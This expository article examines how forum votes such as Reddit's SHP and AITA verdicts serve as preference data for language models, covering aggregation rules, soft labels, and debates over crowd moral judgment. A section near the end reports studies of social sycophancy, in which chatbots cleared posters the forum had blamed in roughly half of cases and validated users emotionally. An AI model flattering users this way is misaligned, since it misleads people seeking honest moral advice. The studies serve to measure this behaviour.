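With three or more answers, a single reward also has to combine people's rankings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse labels that depend on "hidden context", which is information the reward model can't see, such as who labelled the pair. They prove that standard preference learning then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer, up to rescaling, by the average chance that a person prefers it to each of the other answers.

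Suppose the son receives three answers. X says he must support his father for as long as the father needs it, Y suggests paying the rent for three months, and Z says he owes nothing and should refuse. Of the forum's members, 55% rank them X, Y, Z and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. The table shows how often members prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column.

| Answer | Over X | Over Y | Over Z | Average |
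|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, open-ended support | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Y, three months' rent | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| Z, no help | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

The reward model would rate Y highest, although a majority prefers X to both Y and Z. This is a reasonable compromise, because everyone ranks Y first or second while 45% rank X last. But without Z, the refusal, X would win 55 to 45, so adding an answer that nobody ranks first changes which moral advice the model rates highest.

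Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone in the 55% pretended to rank Y last, the averages would be 55% for X, 45% for Y and 50% for Z, and X would win. Forum users could do the same by downvoting a sensible compromise because it competes with their favourite answer.

Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake for each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, switching from one option to another helps half the people by 3 units and harms the other half by 1. In a second case, the switch helps half by 1 and harms half by 3. The average effect is positive in the first case and negative in the second, but people split evenly in both, so no method that uses only such comparisons can always find the option with the greater average benefit. This is a serious loss for moral questions, since a minority may oppose an answer because they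 would bear most of the harm.

### Why vote totals follow a different rule

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, with one person judging each comparison. SHP's labels come from vote totals, which combine the votes of many people who voted on comments separately, and SHP includes only pairs that pass its filters. A developer therefore can't use the result to predict which answer a model trained on SHP will rank higher.

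That depends partly on how freely people upvote. If 100 members hold the rankings above, SHP's formula gives these scores.

| How members vote | X | Y | Z | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They upvote only their first choice | 56 | 46 | 1 | X |
| They upvote their first and second choices | 56 | 101 | 46 | Y |

The label for X and Y reverses between the rows, even though nobody's moral view changes. In the first row, Z also drops out of the dataset because its score is below 2.

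Siththaranjan and colleagues show that individual comparisons would let a developer choose a different rule. Copeland's rule, for example, picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head majorities, which here is X. A developer with only the scores in the second row couldn't apply it, because those scores don't show that 55 people preferred X to Y.

### Using the totals as a soft target

A hard label records only which answer won, while a soft label gives the proportion for each answer, such as 55% for X and 45% for Y. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes soft labels as especially natural where the right label is subjective, because they can preserve legitimate disagreement.

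Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, apply this idea to SHP. Their method, vote-based preference optimization, replaces the usual target of 1 for the winning response with

$$q = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two responses' votes. The constant $c$, which they set to 1, acts like an extra vote for each side and keeps small totals from producing extreme targets. A result of 101 to 9 gives a target of 0.91, and 15 to 14 gives 0.52. Training then minimizes

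$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the first response. The penalty is lowest when $p$ equals $q$, so the model no longer gains by becoming ever more confident. For 55 votes against 45, the target is 0.549. With 550 against 450, it is 0.550. If votes really were separate people's choices between X and Y, the method would therefore remove the false certainty almost completely.

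The researchers added the soft target to DPO and compared the trained models with their starting points, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They also tested a simpler version of DPO that softens every label by the same amount, regardless of the votes. The table shows how often each trained model won.

| Model and test questions | DPO | Same softening for every pair | Vote-based targets |
|---|---|---|---|
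| Pythia 2.8B, SHP questions | 52.9% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, general questions | 55.9% | 49.6% | 57.1% |
| LLaMA 7B, SHP questions | 42.1% | 48.4% | 51.8% |
| LLaMA 7B, general questions | 32.7% | 52.1% | 55.4% |

For Pythia, the vote-based targets improved on DPO by about a point or less, which is within the margin of error. For LLaMA, the gains were large, but softening every label equally produced most of them too. So the benefit for LLaMA seems to come mainly from avoiding overconfident training, and less from the vote counts.

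These tests measure general answer quality, and the judge may be poorly suited to cases where people disagree. When Zhang and colleagues tested an AI judge on MultiPref, it picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8%) as when they agreed (73.1%). Nobody checked whether the vote-trained models handled contested moral questions differently.

### What goes wrong with net scores

Cho and colleagues put SHP's scores into the formula as if they were vote counts, which works poorly when people downvote. In the earlier example with 1,000 voters per comment, upvote shares of 53% and 51% gave scores of 61 and 21, while shares of 95% and 80% gave 901 and 601. The targets would be 0.74 and 0.60, so the pair with the smaller difference in approval would get the more confident target.

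The formula also treats upvotes on separate comments as votes in one contest. In the example where members upvoted their first two choices, Y scored 101 and X scored 56. The target therefore represents 64% of people as preferring Y, although 55% prefer X.

Visibility causes a similar error. In the original thread about the father, the practical comment scored 400 and the one about duty scored 90, which gives a target of 0.82. Some of that lead may exist only because more people saw the practical comment, but a soft label would count the extra votes as moral support.

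In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) estimate each comment's missing upvote and downvote counts by combining its score with the upvote share Reddit supplies for the original post. They then turn the estimated upvotes into a distribution across several comments.

Estimating a comment's downvotes from its post's share of upvotes is better than ignoring downvotes, but the post's share may be very different from the comment's. Suppose a post has 98% upvotes and a comment under it has 300 upvotes and 281 downvotes, for a net score of 19. Applying the post's share to that score would give an estimate of about 19 upvotes and no downvotes. The estimate would hide the disagreement over a contested answer to a popular question, which is a case a developer would want to find.

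### Telling a divided public from an unsure model

A prediction of 50% can mean that the model is confident people are evenly split, or that it is uncertain which side they will take. Lourie and colleagues designed a way to distinguish the two for the verdicts in their AITA dataset, Scruples.

Their model outputs a positive number $\alpha_j$ for each verdict. These numbers describe a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible splits of opinion. With two verdicts, values of 55 and 45 mean that about 55% of people probably choose the first, give or take 5 percentage points. Values of 0.55 and 0.45 give the same average split, but they mean that nearly everyone probably agrees on one verdict and the model can't predict which.

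If $Y_j$ people out of $N$ chose verdict $j$, and $A$ is the sum of the $\alpha$ values, the training penalty is

$$-\log\left[\frac{\Gamma(A)}{\Gamma(N+A)}\prod_j \frac{\Gamma(Y_j+\alpha_j)}{\Gamma(\alpha_j)}\right]$$

plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. The symbol $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. This Dirichlet-multinomial loss uses the count for every verdict, so a 5–4 split and a 500–400 split have different effects. The larger one is much stronger evidence that people are divided.

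With RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, the prediction penalty on test stories fell modestly, from 1.046 to 1.030, compared with 1.609 for a uniform guess. On the development stories, ordinary soft labels did just as well as the Dirichlet method, so most of the improvement probably came from keeping the minority verdicts. A developer could still use the separate measure of uncertainty to decide whether to collect more judgments or accept that people disagree.

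A simple alternative, treating each commenter's verdict as a separate training example, did worse. Its penalty was 1.045, no better than with majority labels. The researchers suspect that stories with thousands more verdicts than others dominated training. Forum votes would raise the same problem, since a few viral threads can collect more votes than hundreds of ordinary ones.

### How well could any model do?

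Divided cases also limit how accurate a model can be. If people split 55–45, even a model that predicts the split exactly can match a randomly chosen person's verdict only 55% of the time. A developer who expects 90% accuracy on such cases would wrongly conclude that the model had failed to learn.

Lourie and colleagues therefore estimate the score of an ideal predictor that knows the true split on every story but not which individuals commented. They first fit a Dirichlet distribution to the splits across the whole dataset. Because eight comments alone are weak evidence, they combine this distribution with each story's observed verdicts to estimate its true split, then calculate the ideal predictor's expected score. In simulations, the method's error was at most 3.1%.

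On the Scruples stories, the ideal predictor's penalty would be 0.742, well below RoBERTa's 1.030. The ideal predictor's macro F1 would be 0.707 out of 1, compared with 0.490 for people. The models of the time could still improve a lot, but even the ideal predictor would fall nearly a third short of a perfect F1 because commenters disagreed. A developer can't calculate this estimate from SHP's scores because it requires a count for each verdict.

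### Newer methods

Most of the newer work no longer assumes one fixed reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a model predicts a range of rewards for each answer. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects people's choices. They tested the method by mixing labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in reward for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% for the mixture. The method detected the conflict without information about which standard each label used.

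Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model on all the annotators' labels. It scored 0.615 at identifying MultiPref pairs that divided annotators, compared with 0.438 for the single-reward model trained on the same labels, and it predicted which response people preferred slightly more accurately. So identifying disagreement didn't require less accurate predictions, although a score of 0.615 is still far from reliable.

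*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a collection of reward functions and trains a separate language model on each. In the 55–45 example, 11 of 20 reward functions could score X higher, and the other 9 could score Y higher. The developer needs to know how the annotators split, but doesn't need to identify them or sort them into groups.

Two 2026 papers make smaller changes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* builds soft labels from individual annotations and counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so 50 votes for X, 40 for Y and 10 ties give X 55%. *MixDPO* notes that standard methods treat every label as equally decisive, and it models how preferences differ in strength.

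How much these methods could recover from SHP depends on what they need.

| Method | What it needs | What SHP's scores can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet-multinomial loss (Lourie and colleagues) | The number of people behind each verdict | Nothing equivalent |
| Vote-based targets (Cho and colleagues) | Votes for each response | Net scores, which hide downvotes |
| Estimated votes (Lin and Wei) | A comment's score and its post's share of upvotes | Both, but the comment's own split is a guess |
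| Distributional preference learning (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Individual choices that conflict | Conflicts between threads, but not within one |
| *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* | The share of people who prefer each response | Only a rough estimate from the scores |

In the fourth row's case, if every thread has 1,000 voters who split 55–45, nearly all the vote labels favour X. A distributional model trained on these labels would show almost no conflict and represent the question as settled.

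Knowing how opinion splits does not settle whose disagreement a model should represent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can match the overall distribution of answers while misrepresenting particular groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that even finding the single policy with the highest average reward across different types of people may require knowing each annotator's identity or type, which datasets often don't record. SHP also lacks this information.

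Publishing separate upvote and downvote counts would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose answer X has 55 upvotes, answer Y has 45, and neither has downvotes. If a hundred people each upvoted one answer, the forum is divided. If 55 people upvoted X and 45 of them also upvoted Y, nobody has shown a preference for Y over X. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to know which votes came from the same person, as the *Cura* researchers did for users who had made their votes public.

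## Do current chatbots judge as the forum does?

Chatbots usually side with the majority on AITA dilemmas where commenters largely agree. They are worse at reproducing the split in opinion when commenters disagree, and most of those tested find many posters not at fault whom the forum blamed. These comparisons can't show whether a chatbot learned any of this from forum votes.

### What a match would prove

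A chatbot could agree with AITA without having trained on any votes, because its training text may have included the forum's verdicts. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) note in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that language models train extensively on Reddit, including AITA.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because later training can override what a model learned from votes. The comparisons are still useful for testing whether the forum's verdicts pass into chatbots more or less intact. If they do, chatbots should share the forum's unusual opinions as well as those that nearly everyone holds.

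### Clear cases and divided ones

Russo and colleagues started with 22,451 AITA posts from the second half of 2024. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each dilemma without the forum's jargon, then asked it three times whether the retelling came from AITA. They kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from AITA. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

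Like Scruples, the dataset counts commenters' verdicts, not votes. It includes only comments that blame the poster or the other party. The paper reports that these make up 98.6% of the verdicts, but its separate shares for the two, 63% and 27%, add up to 90%. Leaving out "no one is wrong" matters most in divided cases, where that verdict is often reasonable.

The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments of it, with some randomness in the model's answers. They then compared the share of "acceptable" answers from the model with the share from commenters. If 55% of commenters judged the son's behavior acceptable and a chatbot did so 95% of the time, the gap would be 0.40.

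The average gap was about 0.25 for the GPT models, about 0.28 for the Claude models, and larger for the other models. A panel that mixed answers from several models had a gap of 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender didn't produce a smaller gap than the GPT models had without a persona, so demographic differences probably don't explain much of the gap, although a one-line persona is a crude test of that.

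An average of 0.25 is less impressive than it sounds. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas in five bands of consensus, from evenly split to unanimous. The last two rows of the table show how two very simple strategies would do, calculated from the midpoint of each band. The other rows are the paper's results.

| How the answers were produced | Average gap | Gap on the most divided dilemmas |
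|---|---|---|
| GPT models | about 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Panel of models | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Panel's gap after the prompting remedy described below | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Always giving the majority's answer | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Tossing a fair coin | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The coin does as well on average as the GPT models, but it does badly where people agree. The models have small gaps on dilemmas with a consensus of at least 0.9 and large gaps where opinion splits. In the most divided cases they often gave the same answer almost every time, usually "acceptable". This is somewhat like the behavior of a reward model trained on majority labels, which also turns a narrow lead into near certainty. But any training that rewards the single most popular answer could have the same effect, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the GPT models were trained on votes.

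### A narrower set of reasons

Commenters and models also explained their judgments, and Russo and colleagues used a classifier to identify the values in those explanations. They grouped 3,783 different expressions into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine values were in both top tens.

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
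|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |

Autonomy is the top value for both commenters and chatbots, but the chatbots rely on it about four times as heavily. A chatbot would therefore be quick to tell the son that the decision is his, whereas commenters would raise a wider range of considerations. Some of this difference may come from wording. Thousands of people phrase the same idea in different ways, while a chatbot tends to repeat itself, so a classifier may find more variety in the comments than the commenters' morals actually have.

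The researchers' remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, changes only the prompt. They count how often commenters mention each of the 60 values, then estimate how the frequencies differ by topic. For each answer, they draw a few values at random in proportion to those frequencies, give each a weight, and tell the model to judge the dilemma using that profile. One answer about the son might put most weight on compassion and another on justice.

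This lowered the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08, and the ten most common values fell from 81.6% of the models' mentions to 51.3%. Random profiles are bound to make answers more varied, and on the most divided dilemmas the method did only as well as coin flips. But coin flips couldn't produce an average gap of 0.08, so the profiles must have kept the models close to the majority where there was one. The researchers apparently took the value frequencies from the same comments they used for testing, which may make the result look better than it is. Someone who asks a chatbot once would also see only one of these answers. Russo and colleagues suggest combining several perspectives in one reply but didn't test this.

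The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. The size of the gap may have changed with 2026 models, but nobody seems to have published the same comparison for them.

### How the question changes the verdict

Comparing a chatbot's verdicts with the forum's assumes that the chatbot's verdicts are stable. Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Another model rewrote each of their 2,939 AITA posts in eleven ways that were meant to preserve the conflict. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all 100 preserved it.

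| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to persuade, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retelling in the first person without AITA's terms | 21.3% |
| Retelling in the third person | 27.3% |

The retellings had a clear effect, but the small edits did not, because the models contradicted themselves 8.3% of the time even when they saw an unchanged post again. The retellings are also a problem for *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, because its commenters read the original posts while its models read retellings. Some of the gap between commenters and models may come from the rewriting.

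Attempts to persuade the models sometimes had the opposite effect. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all posts, similar self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, whereas a chatbot that just agreed with users would have lowered it.

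The format of the request affected verdicts more than most changes to the story did. On unaltered posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a separate system message changed 22.5%. When the researchers gave the models only the dilemma, with no request for a verdict, 55% changed. In a sample balanced across verdicts, the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Another model inferred the verdicts from these free-form answers. Human checkers agreed only moderately on which of the five verdicts applied, but they agreed 88.7% of the time on whether the answer blamed the narrator, so the fall is probably real.

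A chatbot may therefore seem much closer to AITA on a benchmark that requires a verdict than it would to a user. The son is unlikely to ask for one of five labels. If he just describes his father's request, he will probably get sympathy and practical suggestions.

Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, with 8.9% changing after edits to the post. Verdicts that no one was wrong changed 54.0% of the time, although another passage in the paper gives 30.2%. Verdicts from models that write out their reasoning first were not clearly more stable.

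The four main models also disagreed with one another. Any two gave the same verdict on 63.4% to 77.3% of the posts, so they can't all faithfully reproduce the forum's verdicts, though each could have learned something from the forum.

Material unrelated to the dilemma can shift a verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used 250 AITA dilemmas that Sachdeva and van Nuenen had collected for an earlier comparison of chatbots. Before each dilemma, they added a short unrelated story, such as an account of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. Negative stories generally had the largest effect, shifting the probability of a verdict by up to 28 percentage points on average, but not in a consistent direction. Three of the four models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, was less sensitive, so the finding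 is stronger evidence about small models than about the chatbots most people use.

### Siding with the person who asks

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested for it with 2,000 AITA posts whose top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 whose top comment cleared them. In one post, someone had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. The forum blamed the poster, but GPT-4o cleared them and called their intention to clean up "commendable". The table shows how often four of the eight models gave a different verdict from the forum's when they had to choose one of the two.

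| Model | Cleared a poster the forum blamed | Blamed a poster the forum cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% |
| Average of all eight | 44% | 25% |

Gemini was harsher than the forum, so training on internet text doesn't necessarily make a model lenient. Asking GPT-4o for direct advice, "even if critical", reduced its first error rate to 41% but raised its second to 10%.

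A larger study by some of the same researchers got a similar result. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models, including GPT-5, on 2,000 posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of them.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports the most recent results, from tests of four chatbots in April and May 2026. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as its default model during the study. The tests used 1,000 pairs of posts. One post in each pair was by someone the forum had cleared, and the other told the same story from the opposing side. In one post, for example, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the paired post the mother asks whether she was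 wrong to go. The table shows how often a chatbot cleared both narrators.

| Chatbot | In the consumer app | Through the developers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 22.1% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 82.3% |

Klem and Peters treat clearing both sides as inconsistent, which seems too strict. The chatbots could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't in the wrong, so one that thought neither the mother nor the teenager had done anything wrong would have to clear both. The test also has no human baseline. AITA's commenters judged only the original post, and they might have cleared the mother too if she had been the one to write in. (The study's other measures, such as whether an answer softens criticism, depend on an AI judge that agreed only weakly with people.)

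### Where the leniency could come from

The chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested did not simply repeat AITA's verdicts. About half the time, they cleared posters whom AITA had blamed. The posts came from older collections, so the models may well have read the original threads, including the verdicts.

This doesn't completely rule out the forum as a source, because AITA is lenient too. In Scruples, 63% of judgments clear the poster. A model that learned this and picked the more likely verdict whenever it was unsure would clear many people the forum would blame. Votes could add to this leniency, because SHP's threads probably overrepresent posters whom the forum defended. But these explanations don't account for Gemini's harshness, or for models that rarely blame a narrator unless someone asks for a verdict.

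Training on users' own preferences is a more convincing explanation. AITA's voters are mostly bystanders who lose nothing if the poster is wrong. But when a chatbot's user rates its answer, the user is also the person being judged.

In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either defended or criticized what they had done. Those whose chatbot defended them rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer flattery to a balanced answer. The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), reports three experiments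 with 2,405 participants in total.

Preference data shows some of the same bias. *Social Sycophancy* examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSYS-Chat-1M, none of which consists of forum votes. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones. The comparison didn't cover whether an answer cleared the user of blame, so it only partly supports the explanation.

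Chatbots' style also suggests that Reddit's votes are not the main influence on them. In *Social Sycophancy*, models answering 3,027 requests for advice offered emotional validation 76% of the time, compared with 22% for human answers from Reddit users and advice columnists. The models used indirect language 87% of the time, compared with 20% for the human answers. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit voters reward concise, direct advice, so a chatbot shaped mainly by those votes should be blunter than these models were.

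Some of the leniency may not come from preference data. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides more than twice as often in the app as through the developers' interface, although Klem and Peters selected the same model for both. They suggest that companies give their apps extra instructions to be warm and supportive, but they couldn't see those instructions. DeepSeek cleared both sides much less often in its app than through the developers' interface, so an app's settings don't always make a chatbot more lenient.

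On gender, the models look more like the forum. Among posters whom AITA blamed, the models in *Social Sycophancy* were more likely than average to agree with the verdict if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to clear the poster if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. *Social Sycophancy* found the same tendency, though weaker, in the forum's own verdicts. One would expect a chatbot to pick up this kind of tendency from AITA, but the models could have learned it without training on votes, from the comments or from other writing about husbands and wives.

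## Is a high vote count a reason to teach a model that judgment?

A high vote count is a reason to take a moral judgment seriously, but on its own it is a weak reason to train a model to repeat that judgment. Votes show what the voters approve of, and the voters may be wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually can't tell that the answer is based on the opinions of forum users.

### The case for votes

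Forum users vote on real people's problems, whereas a paid annotator often judges a one-line description that isn't about anyone in particular. A son who posts about his father, for example, must decide what to do about the rent. Voters may also know things an annotator doesn't. Academics, for instance, are better placed than most people to say what an anonymous reviewer owes an author.

Votes also cost a developer almost nothing. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. The total was nearly £16,000, or about £2 for each of the dataset's 8,011 chatbot conversations. The two raspberry comments in SHP drew at least 504 votes between them for free. PRISM participants did far more for £2 than click an arrow, but even at a few pence per click, buying as many votes as a large forum collects would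 be unaffordable.

Jiang and colleagues, who trained the Delphi model to predict everyday moral judgments, give another argument for learning from people's judgments. They point out that written principles conflict, as a rule against lying and a rule against hurting people do when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings. A model needs some way to choose between them. Somebody also has to pick the principles, and starting from many people's judgments of particular cases leaves less of that choice to the researchers. In 1951, the philosopher John Rawls similarly suggested putting cases to a range of people and looking for the pattern in their answers.

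Delphi's judgments came from crowdworkers, but the argument applies at least as well to votes. It has limits, though, because a developer who uses votes still chooses the forums and the filters. For example, SHP's minimum score of 2, which voters didn't choose, affects which moral views a model is trained on.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The most ambitious argument for votes is that large groups tend to be right. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved that a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong.

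Suppose one of two answers is correct and each voter has a 55% chance of choosing it. A majority of 100 voters then picks the correct answer about 82% of the time. With 600 voters, the figure is above 99%, as Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, notes. (His figure for 100 voters is 85%, which is slightly too high even if a coin toss settles ties.)

The same arithmetic turned a 55% majority into near-certain training labels, but in that case 55% was the share of people who favoured an answer. Here it is each person's chance of being right, so a majority vote filters out mistakes. Which description fits a moral thread depends on whether the other 45% have made an error or hold a different value, and the vote count is the same in both cases.

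### Are the voters independent?

Secret votes aren't necessarily independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistake because they share evidence. On AITA the shared evidence is the post, so a son who leaves out his unpaid loan misleads every voter in the same direction.

Suppose posters give a fair account in 70% of threads, and each voter then has a 60% chance of judging correctly. In the other 30%, the poster leaves out something important and the chance falls to 40%. A single voter is right 54% of the time. A very large crowd is right about 70% of the time, because it judges nearly all of the fair threads correctly and almost none of the misleading ones. That is much better than one person, but more voters can't improve on it, so a score of 10,000 is hardly more trustworthy than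 a score of 1,000.

People also follow one another. In *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Hill and Garner argue that public moral judgments are too conformist for the theorem to apply. They are responding to the philosopher Neil Levy, who holds that the number of people who express a moral view is evidence for it, much as two friends who agree on a restaurant bill are more likely to be right than the one who disagrees. Hill and Garner cite survey research in which about 30% of Americans hid their opposition to affirmative action when interviewers asked directly. They also cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people misjudged the length of a line 1% of the time when alone and 37% of the time after others had agreed on a wrong answer.

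The survey finding matters less for Reddit, because votes there are normally private and people have little reason to fake them. In this respect, a vote is better evidence of what someone thinks than a public statement. Asch's result is more worrying. Hill and Garner report that a later review of such experiments found no significant effect of anonymity on conformity, which suggests that many people had taken the group's answer as evidence. Reddit voters can do the same with a visible score, and the herding experiments suggest that some do.

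Still, Schamberger notes that versions of the theorem hold when votes are moderately correlated, and even when an opinion leader has some influence. Herding is therefore a reason to give a large score less weight, but not to ignore it.

### Are they more likely right than wrong?

A shared prejudice can make voters right less often than a coin toss would be, and the theorem then implies that adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter has a 45% chance of being right, a majority of 600 is right less than 1% of the time.

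Schamberger doubts that voters generally meet the condition on political questions. He argues that if moral facts were the same everywhere and legislators tended to find them, democracies would make much the same decisions. But some parliaments have legalized euthanasia, same-sex marriage or certain drugs while others have refused. He thinks different circumstances between countries explain only a small part of this variation.

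His argument is about parliaments, but it also applies to forums. *Cura* estimated that posts popular with r/Liberal voters tend to be unpopular with r/Conservative voters. If two large crowds back opposite answers to the same moral question, at least one of them is wrong, so at least one forum probably fails the theorem's conditions, and we can't tell which from the scores.

Someone could argue that what is right depends on a community's own norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that such a social fact could be the correct answer, as long as it exists before the vote. Forum members would then be well qualified to judge, but their votes would establish only what their community accepts. That helps someone who asks whether it is rude to bring an uninvited guest to a wedding, but it is much less useful to a son whose family doesn't share the forum's norms.

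The theorem also makes a more basic assumption than either condition, which is that everyone is answering the same question. Upvotes don't meet that assumption. If most voters are good at spotting the more practical comment, a high score is excellent evidence that the comment is practical, but it may be no evidence about what the son owes.

### The dispute over Delphi

Critics of Delphi reject averaging as a way to find moral answers. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), the published version of *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues discuss a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. An ox's weight can be checked, and they think it is a category error to treat morality the same way. They point to prejudice against Roma people, which majorities hold in parts of Europe. Slavery also once had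 wide support, and a model trained on the approved answers of a slaveholding society would have learned to defend it.

Their other objections concern what happens after training. They argue that moral views improve through argument, and that a minority cannot argue with a model trained on a past majority's views. They call this "populism without democracy". They also say that this kind of training blurs responsibility, since the annotators never learn what a model does with their judgments and its developers can present its answers as common sense. Forum voters are even further removed from the model than Delphi's annotators, who at least knew they were producing data.

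In reply, Jiang and colleagues distinguish describing moral beliefs from prescribing them. The World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981, and people don't read its tables as instructions. Jiang and colleagues say Delphi's outputs can be read the same way. Claiming that everyone should follow the majority would require a further argument, which they don't offer. They also oppose using Delphi for moral advice.

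The Delphi team's position is strongest on conflicting judgments. Talat and colleagues argue that training a moral model on judgments that contradict one another amounts to wanting a self-contradictory ethics. But moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work toward consistent principles, a method called reflective equilibrium, so conflicting data is no objection in principle. Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi doesn't reconcile the judgments itself, and neither does a reward model trained on votes.

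The critics' strongest point is about how people receive the output. A survey shows who answered and how they split, but Delphi returned answers like "it's rude" with no indication of whose judgment that was or how many people disagreed. Its makers first billed it as a "moral machine", according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, and the public sent it more than four million queries. The team also used loose wording in its earlier paper, where it wrote that Delphi usually "predicts the correct judgment". In the 2025 version, it wrote more carefully that Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels.

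Describing moral opinions is harder to separate from prescribing them once a model's predictions control something. In one of the Delphi team's experiments, the model helped write stories by selecting the most morally positive of several candidate sentences, so its description of people's opinions served as a standard. A reward model's scores always serve as a standard, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert and colleagues list the belief that a higher reward means better behaviour among the assumptions built into RLHF. A developer who trains a chatbot on votes therefore can't say, as the Delphi team does, that the model only describes people's opinions.

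Common tests of moral ability can hide the difference between matching people's moral judgments and judging well. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate language models' ethical competence, and they warn that existing tests focus mainly on matching human judgments. Similarly, a model that perfectly predicted schoolchildren's answers to mathematics problems would repeat their mistakes and still get a perfect score on a test of how well it matched their answers.

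The critics' alternative is less convincing. Talat and colleagues compare AI safety to a seat belt, which protects people without any understanding of ethics. That may suit a system that sorts documents, but the son will ask a chatbot about his father whether or not anyone approves, and almost any useful reply involves some view of what matters. The chatbot's developers will inevitably influence that view, but they don't have to base it on vote counts alone.

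Jiang and colleagues now favour combining people's judgments with principles that can overrule them, as Rawls later did. One version of Delphi breaks a situation into parts, adds judgments based on ten moral rules such as "do not kill", and selects the most consistent set. They built it partly because the original model had labelled genocide acceptable "if it creates jobs". No crowd had voted for that answer, so the error was the model's. The same approach could work with votes, but it gives up some of the neutrality that made votes attractive, because someone has to write the rules.

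### Separate votes for agreement

The simplest way to avoid some of these problems is to ask voters two questions instead of one. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, added a second vote on comments in 2022. One vote is for a comment's overall quality and affects its position on the page, and the other records only whether the reader agrees.

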